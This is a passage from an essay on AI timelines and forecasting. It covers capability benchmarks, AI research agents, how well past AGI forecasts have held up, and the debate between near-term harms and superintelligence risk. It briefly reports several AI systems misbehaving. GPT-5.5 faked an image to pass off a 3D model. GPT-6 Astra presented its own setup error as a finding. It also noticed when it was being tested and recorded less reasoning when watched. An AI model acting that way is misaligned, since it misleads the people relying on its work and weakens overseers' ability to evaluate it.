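There is some evidence that AI is improving at more than the tasks developers can easily score. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 job tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. They found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. But they included only tasks that a language model could do with text, so their results leave out many of the parts of a job that benchmarks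 also miss.

### The reliability gap

A 50% time horizon is a poor guide to whether AI can replace a worker, because few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

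The gap is a factor of almost 11. In the earlier example with a β of 1, it was only a factor of 4. Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for Opus 4.5 gives a much gentler slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(289 minutes / 27 minutes) ≈ 0.58

On that curve, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. This figure is rough, because small errors in β change the result a lot at that distance from the middle of the curve. A gap this wide between the 50% and 80% horizons would also weaken the extrapolation to December 2028. On the fast trend, the 50% horizon reaches 3,400 hours by then, but the 80% horizon would be about 320 hours instead of 850. Even 320 hours is two months of full-time work, and reliability has been improving. By April 2026, the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

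Errors can also build up over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. This is too pessimistic for a system that can notice its mistakes and repair them. Programmers make errors all day, but they run the code, see it crash and try again. If an AI repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it completes the 20-step job 82% of the time. The table shows how much this matters for longer jobs:

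| Share of errors repaired | Success over 20 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | Almost 0% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 82% | 13% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% |

METR's figures for Opus 4.5 don't fit the simple version either. The model had a 50% chance of success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is its horizon. If it had made independent errors at a constant rate, it would have had an 80% chance on tasks of about 93 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks of 27 minutes or less. On tasks four times as long as its horizon, a constant error rate would give a 6% chance of success, while the fitted curve gives about 31%. So the model failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than it would have at a constant error rate. The model's ability to repair its errors may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that it could do some tasks of any length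 and lacked a skill needed for others.

Trying again helps when a model makes random errors but not when it lacks a skill, though people can learn which tasks it fails at and do those themselves. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that its newest public model answered 62.5% of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If its errors were random and all the questions equally hard, it was right about 91% of the time on each attempt. If it got the same questions right every time and always missed the rest, it was right only 62.5% of the time.

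AI seems best at repairing errors when something outside the model reveals them. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer. Anthropic chose this demonstration, but it would have been impossible if errors simply accumulated. Errors that stopped the computer from starting would also have been easy to detect.

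Without such a sign, AI can miss even large mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, and Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

### Can AI do research alone?

The most direct published test of AI as a researcher is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is facing unfamiliar data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on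 each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

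The agents mostly went wrong when interpreting their results. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own first ideas, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and concluded that a whole class of methods wouldn't work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

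AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents should have changed the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. So an AI may fail to fix an error even after noticing it.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also noisy, and Kirgis and colleagues cite trials at NeurIPS suggesting that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. But neither paper was borderline, and in a further run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, repeated nearly all of the failures. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the same team, describes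 the results as early evidence.

The study also suggests a way to measure research taste, which plays a large part in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Suppose a company can test 20 ideas a month and one idea in ten works. Someone who picks at random will find two good ideas, and someone whose picks work 30% of the time will find six with the same chips. A measure of taste could compare the success rates of AI and people. It would also have to count good ideas that an AI dropped too early, since Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents were better at proposing ideas than at judging when to drop them.

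It isn't yet known whether developers can train this kind of judgement. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, their verdicts could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The study can't show that they have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test with both strong and weak papers would be more informative.

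Newer models have similar problems, at least in biology. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, reports "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes examples from the documentation, such as citing research of little relevance and overestimating how new a small variation is.

OpenAI's evidence comes from its own research. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. People had to help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If that share still held in October, when the agents' success rate on such tasks was 35%, they completed fewer than 18% of them without help. A system that needs help can still save a lot of time, but it isn't a Superhuman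 AI Researcher. The two-week horizon for the end of 2028, calculated earlier from OpenAI's records, also counts any tasks that agents completed with human help.

One reply is that AI companies may not need much original research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that a great deal of AI research is software engineering, such as making complex systems run more efficiently. A company that improved its models mainly this way could automate most of its progress with AI that couldn't write a paper NeurIPS would accept. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

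That share probably matters more for forecasts than the two rejections do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* begins to estimate it by dividing an AI company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The list leaves out how much each task contributes to progress. If choosing the research direction takes 2% of researchers' time but determines half of what the company achieves, automating the other 98% would leave people in control of the most important part.

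### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete paid projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 jobs that freelancers had done for clients, including animation, architecture, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale AI, the median time for a job was about 11.5 hours and the median pay was $200. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

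When the index began in October 2025, the best AI succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The record was 15.8% in July 2026, and by 10 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% (99 of the 240 projects), according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The Center for AI Safety describes this as a doubling every three months and thinks AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people.

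Much of the rise comes from one model. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place, passed on 21.3% of the projects, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 20.8%. AI also had better tools in the later tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July a separate AI critic checked each piece of work and sent it back for revision until the critic approved it or the money ran out. This is a fair way to test what AI can do, but part of the improvement since 2025 may be due to the critic.

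An automated grader is no substitute for a human judge. One built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI is still weak at operating 3D software.

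The index also casts doubt on extending time horizons to other kinds of work. In July, the models' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer. AI still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but it took only minutes to finish other projects that would take a person hours. METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for AI may hold for software but not for remote work in general. If so, the length of the programming tasks AI can complete would be a poor basis for predicting when it will do an architect's job.

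AI does well at logos, sound effects, reports and data collection. It still struggles with projects in which many files have to be consistent with each other, such as a house plan and its 3D model. The index also leaves out conversations with clients and work that lasts for months, so AI's success on 41.3% of these projects doesn't show that it could do the same share of all remote work.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, which requires more background knowledge. Hong and colleagues graded AI on regular tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards they apply to people. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer and older models in *How good are Fable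 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

These results slightly understate how much of the work AI can do, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that task. If a test drops each task once AI masters it, only the tasks that AI still fails will remain.

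### Missing ability or slow adoption?

AI has spread quickly, but its measured effects on output are modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that about 53% of people had adopted generative AI within three years of it becoming widely available, a faster spread than that of personal computers or the internet. Yet most executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect on their companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

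The software figures may not mean the extra code was bad. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work of producing a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so a team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe, may not have sped up because AI can't do it well, or because companies haven't yet let AI do it.

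Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that the economic effects are small because AI still lacks some of the abilities the work requires. If AI meets 65% of a task's requirements, someone still has to find and fix everything else, which may take almost as long as doing the task. In a survey in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced. Only 15% reported having less work than a year earlier, while 45% reported having more.

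On this view, AI's economic effects could also arrive suddenly. In July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project in the Remote Labor Index. At its 15.8% success rate, each acceptable result cost up to $950, while the average freelancer earned roughly $580 per project. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget comes to about $360 per acceptable result. A client would still have to pay someone to identify the acceptable results, but AI may have gone from more expensive than a freelancer to cheaper in four months.

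Slow adoption must also explain part of the gap, since companies can't have reorganised their work around a model released in November. Surveys covering the past three years mostly measure the effects of much weaker AI. But slow adoption can't explain the failures in the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, because the researchers in both were eager to use AI, gave it the necessary access and let it try the whole task. These tests are better evidence of what AI can do than economic statistics, and they show that important abilities were still missing in the autumn of 2026.

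They might still understate what the AI companies have, because stronger models exist inside them:

| Evidence | AI systems involved |
|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, research papers | Public models from mid-2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Public models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Epoch AI, staff tasks | Public models, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, research intern | OpenAI's agents at work inside the company |
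| METR, doubling at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, including some it had not released |

At Anthropic, the difference between released and internal models seems too small to explain the conflicting results. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the released model is a variant of one that METR studied as an unreleased system, though METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research. Mowshowitz considers the released model reasonably close to the best internal one. So a model about as good as those that helped speed up Anthropic's research still couldn't meet Epoch's standard for its employees.

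The two results are compatible because they come from different ways of using AI. Researchers at Anthropic can give a model the parts of a project it does well and supply the judgement themselves, so it can speed up their work without being able to replace any of them. Epoch's test measures whether AI can do the whole task. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to pass that kind of test in AI research, so the acceleration METR measured is only indirect evidence that one will arrive in 2027. More direct evidence would be an AI working for weeks without help on a research question nobody had answered, and producing results that experts in the field wanted to use.

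## How earlier forecasts have fared

People have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1950s, and anyone who expects it by 2028 has to explain why so many of those dates passed without it. But AI has also reached some milestones years before most forecasters expected, and people who think AGI is decades away have to account for that.

### Deadlines that passed

Herbert Simon, who co-wrote one of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. He and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, which took 39 years.

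In 2020 Elon Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved this to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Two of these four dates have now passed. Musk hasn't published a model behind any of them, so the misses are mostly a reason to be very skeptical of his own next date.

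Lists of failed deadlines are also lopsided, because until AGI exists, a forecast can only fail by being too early. A forecast made in 1965 that AGI was 200 years away would not yet have been proved wrong. But if AGI arrived in 2030, that forecast would have missed by 135 years and Simon's by 45.

### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people who predict AI have any skill at it. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the source gave a range, the year by which it put the chance of AI at 50% if it gave one, and the median expert's answer if it reported a group. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or above human level.

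Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions often differed by fifty years, but more than a third put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 labelled as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. They also found little support for the theory that people expect AI just before their own deaths.

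The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. The column they had apparently used showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model or an argument. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong divided the predictions again:

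| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The data are very sparse, but AGI researchers seem to expect AI sooner than other AI researchers do, perhaps because optimists are more likely to enter the field. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection moves a group's median forecast about two decades earlier. This is a good reason to discount forecasts from people at AI companies. It probably applies to the AI Futures Project too, since people who think AGI is far off have less reason to spend their careers forecasting it.

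The clustering remained after the correction. Longer forecasts fit it better than a forecast of AGI in two years, which is well outside the cluster, although people sometimes cite it against short timelines as evidence that AGI is always twenty years away. Of the four medians compared earlier, those of AI Impacts, Samotsvety and the Forecasting Research Institute fall 18, 18 and 24 years after people gave their answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, the distance has also shrunk, from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

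Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind", meaning steady work and spending, and "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. So a forecast that extends a trend is reliable only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, and many forecasters skip that step. Simon's prediction failed mainly for this reason, and today's extrapolations of time horizons could too.

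### Forecasts that came too late

Nobody can yet score forecasts that AGI will arrive late, but some forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute compared predictions from a tournament it ran in 2022 with what happened. The median expert had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. The experts had given this about a 9% chance by then, and the superforecasters about 2%.

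AI forecasting specialists have made similar mistakes. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. More recently, Redwood Research expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long. METR (2025) wrote in August that if trends held, AI might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". That may still prove right, but little in it suggested the doubling that METR would report at Anthropic fifteen months later.

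Some forecasts have been too high and others too low, though. Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. The companies trying to build AGI, however, earned about twice as much as respondents expected.

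The AI Futures Project's miss in August 2026 was more serious because it concerned the feedback on which its forecasts depend. Even its fastest model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later. An event with a 4% chance does happen one time in 25. But suppose the group had thought there was a 20% chance that its model was much too slow, and that a better model would have given this acceleration a 40% chance. If METR's estimate is correct, the chance that the model was too slow rises to

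(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 0.71

or 71%. It would rise much less if METR might have overestimated the acceleration, so the miss is only as certain as METR's estimate.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions in April 2025 that people can check it month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would be able to order a meal but would often bungle tasks, while coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. In late 2025, the fictional company OpenBrain would train a model with 200 times the computing power used for GPT-4. AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in 2027 coding would be fully automated and superintelligence would follow.

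Kokotajlo already had a good record with scenario forecasts. In one he published in 2021, he got many things wrong but predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

*Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that the world was only about a month behind the scenario. But August was just five months after publication, so taking six months to get there is about 83% of the predicted pace.

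Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the whole of 2025 the following February. They compared the actual pace with the predicted pace for each quantity and then averaged over categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. Most of the story's descriptions of events were on schedule. The numbers were mixed:

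| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Two versions of the trend | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The last row has two figures because the group had published a graph with an error. Progress matched the trend the model actually produced, but was a third slower than the trend in the graph.

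The story's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends 12 months later. If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, as graded, the takeoff would begin 32 months after publication and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### Behind schedule and ahead of it

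Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments can be true, because the 65% is an average over many quantities for 2025, including benchmark scores, revenue and chips, while the November claim is about how much AI speeds up progress at one company in the autumn of 2026.

AI can also be behind a forecast while improving faster than the forecast predicted. Suppose a scenario has models gaining 20 points on a capabilities index by some date and 25 points a year after that. If they have gained only 15 points by that date but are now gaining 30 a year, they are 5 points behind and will catch up in a year if those rates hold.

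A rough calculation supports the November claim. The 1.9 in *AI 2027* is a speedup for software research only, which produces about half of overall progress. If computing power grows at its old rate, AI has to make software progress 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, since the average of 1 and 2.4 is 1.7. That software speedup of 2.4 is already above the scenario's 1.9. But at the low end of METR's range, AI makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast and software progress 1.4 times as fast, which would put the world behind the scenario on this measure too.

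In February, AI's help with research was behind schedule. The AI Futures Project explained that the story's starting figure was too high because METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, AI was helping about as much as the group had originally thought it was at the start of that year. By November, AI's help was five months ahead of schedule, probably partly because it had grown extremely fast and partly because the two assessments used evidence that doesn't match. The February grade relied on METR's trial and a staff survey, while the November figure comes mostly from the scores of Anthropic's models and evidence that the company removed.

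*AI 2027* seems to have greatly overestimated the work AI can do alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI completes 80% of research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that *AI 2027* overestimated these lengths by a factor of more than 100. Part of this gap exists because the two used different tasks. *AI 2027* used METR's task lengths, and an expert can sometimes finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Even so, a hundredfold gap is almost seven doublings, or more than two years of progress if lengths double every four months.

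### Changing forecasts

Both leading forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their median dates for AGI many times. The figures for April 2026 subtract the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
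| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, the group gave the same milestone a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The exact size of this latest change is unclear because the November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the group hadn't made clear whether its earlier forecasts that year did too.

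Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they did not reach it independently. Lifland thinks he moved his date earlier in mid-2024 partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who had short timelines, and Kokotajlo moved his later in February 2025 mainly because of an argument Lifland was developing. Mother Jones describes the wider group of people who worry about AI takeover as a small world. When many of them change their dates after the same report, their changes amount to one piece of evidence.

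A forecaster who never changed an estimate during these years would have ignored a lot of evidence, but there is a limit to how much a good forecaster's estimates should move. If someone gives an event a probability p and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a starting estimate of 50%. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60% has already made squared changes of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and the final move to 0% or 100% will add more. One such case could be bad luck, but if many forecasters did this, they would be overreacting to news.

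One of Kokotajlo's revisions seems to have depended partly on a single model. In April 2026, he moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought automation would need from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the whole move. His other reasons were mostly new measurements from METR.

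Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite complaint about the November updates, that they were overdue. He asks whether people really needed METR's staff to confirm what the companies had already told them, and whether they are "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on a graph of Anthropic's scores. In April, the AI Futures Project had given the companies some credit, noting that researchers it respected kept predicting earlier dates for automated research than its own, but it put little weight on this.

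Mowshowitz is right that a large jump in response to partly old news suggests an earlier mistake. The report still provided new evidence, because the companies have a financial interest in seeming close to AGI, while METR took no payment and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Changing a forecast in November was reasonable, but someone who had taken Anthropic's earlier figure of at least 1.5 times seriously should have changed it less.

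### How far to adjust

Past errors suggest a rough correction for each side's forecasts. A forecast made in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in September 2027 allows ten months. If progress again runs at 65 to 75% of the predicted pace, it will take 13 to 15 months, until around the beginning of 2028. On the other side, the experts of 2022 expected AI to take eight years to win an Olympiad gold medal, and it took three. Shortening the Forecasting Research Institute's 24-year forecast by the same ratio gives nine years, or 2035. That correction is probably too large, because AI has improved unusually quickly at mathematics.

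Someone whose median is 2050 should therefore move it earlier, perhaps by as much as a decade, while *AI 2027*'s grade alone justifies moving a 2027 date by only a few months. But the correction for short timelines assumes that the forecasters are right about what AGI requires and wrong only about the pace. Simon was wrong about what it required, so adjusting for pace would not have corrected his date. Anyone who thinks today's forecasters might be making the same mistake should still leave a substantial chance of AGI arriving decades later, however well *AI 2027* has done so far.

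## Whether short timelines make near-term concerns less important

AI already harms people. Police forces have arrested the wrong person because of a faulty face match, and some governments use AI to watch their citizens. Criminals clone voices to commit fraud. People make sexual deepfakes of real people, usually without their consent. Some illustrators and translators have lost work. In arguments about timelines, "near-term concerns" covers these harms and often older problems such as disease and poverty, which compete with AI risk for donors, researchers and political attention.

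The phrase "near-term concerns" mixes several ideas. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" to describe how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. If AGI is decades away, a concern that is near-term in one of these senses is mostly near-term in the others, but this no longer holds if AGI arrives by 2028. A catastrophe caused by superintelligence would then be near in time, but it would still involve far more advanced AI than today's and be much less certain than voice fraud. Today's AI can also have long-lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that injustices from current algorithms could make society permanently more unequal.

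### The argument from stakes and time

People who give near-term concerns lower priority usually argue from the size of the possible catastrophe. A superintelligence that nobody could control might kill everyone. With eight billion people now alive, a 5% chance of that means 400 million expected deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and would take more than 600 years to kill as many people.

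*Big bang, low bar* defends the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. The essay replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this principle, the editors needed to show that a catastrophe was extremely improbable, not just call it speculative.

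Some people accept this reasoning even though they think catastrophe is unlikely. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is about to join Harvard's school of public policy, told Shapira in June 2026 that he put the chance of doom at 5 to 10%. He thought this was enough to "dominate the impact calculus", provided people can lower it.

None of this requires AGI to be close. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey showing that experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent.

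Short timelines add urgency. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could spend the next ten years on malaria and still have at least eight left for superintelligence, while someone who expects it in 2028 has to choose between them now. The second person might also reason that if the world gets through the arrival of superintelligence safely, people can return to working on discrimination and poverty, perhaps with much better tools, whereas nobody could do so after human extinction.

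80,000 Hours gives another reason to act early, which is that companies would have more to lose by pausing once AI does all the research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month, but at that stage a competitor could do several months' worth of work during the same pause. Safety tests may also become unreliable when people most need them, which would undermine a rule that companies must stop when a model fails one. About half the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

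Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff from several rival AI companies had signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to build tools to "pace" AI development. The statement singled out AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. These tools would take time to build, and the shortest forecasts for AGI leave very little of it.

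The argument that short timelines make near-term concerns less important is weakest on what people can achieve in two years. A risk can be enormous but hard to reduce, so a donor can't infer from its size what another million dollars would achieve. Two years may be too short to train new researchers or negotiate a treaty, whereas a bed net delivered next month starts protecting a child immediately, whatever happens in 2028.

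Short timelines also give people more reason to worry about some near-term harms, even if they worry more about superintelligence. If AI matches capable people at nearly all cognitive work by 2028, job loss will soon be a much bigger problem, and fraud and surveillance will be cheaper and harder to detect.

### The charge of distraction

The complaint that superintelligence distracts from present harms is older than the current forecasts. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a Microsoft researcher, calling it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The dispute grew in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

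Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. But they objected that the letter ignored ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of fake media and the concentration of power. Their examples of people affected included immigrants at borders monitored by AI, artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' outputs.

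Gebru and her colleagues also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame, because people who think of an AI system as an agent with its own intentions may forget that a company chose to build and sell it. DAIR's statement called for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. Mitchell, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

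Bender went further two months later, after the heads of AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023), she accused "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to draw attention away from their own practices, such as data theft and heavy energy use. This claim about motive is harder to prove than a claim about effects, because a company can sincerely fear its product and still benefit when others fear it.

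A more careful version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI is a bad goal for the field because people who use the term disagree about what it means, and that this vagueness lets interested parties attach whatever hopes or fears support "their calls for more power and resources". They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately defined AGI as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profit, which is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter.

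Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that a single grand goal draws computing power and talent towards a few rich companies and leaves out the people whom AI affects. They would rather have many specific goals, chosen with help from other disciplines and the communities concerned, and computing power spread more evenly. They can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem, but they think the word has become too closely tied to hype for a new definition to help much.

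This criticism applies well to vague claims, such as Altman's about "early versions" of superintelligence. It applies less well to a forecast of when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones, because that forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. The 2023 statement now looks weakest where it treats "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, since AI now competes with people in mathematics and programming, but its list of harms doesn't depend on that judgement.

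### Casper's objection to timelines

Casper accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but thinks "What are your timelines?" is the wrong question. In "Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge" (2025), he argues that the question assumes a single critical moment after which humanity has either succeeded or failed. Powerful technologies have usually spread, and he expects AI to do the same. Some of the people who then control it will be malicious or reckless, so a company will not make the world safe just by making its own AI perfectly obedient.

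Casper compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have largely ensured that nuclear weapons explode only when someone wants them to, yet the world remains in danger because of what governments might choose to do. Casper therefore wants governments to hire more experts, make companies more transparent and prepare for disasters. He also thinks AI companies find it convenient to describe safety as a technical problem, because solving it their way could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

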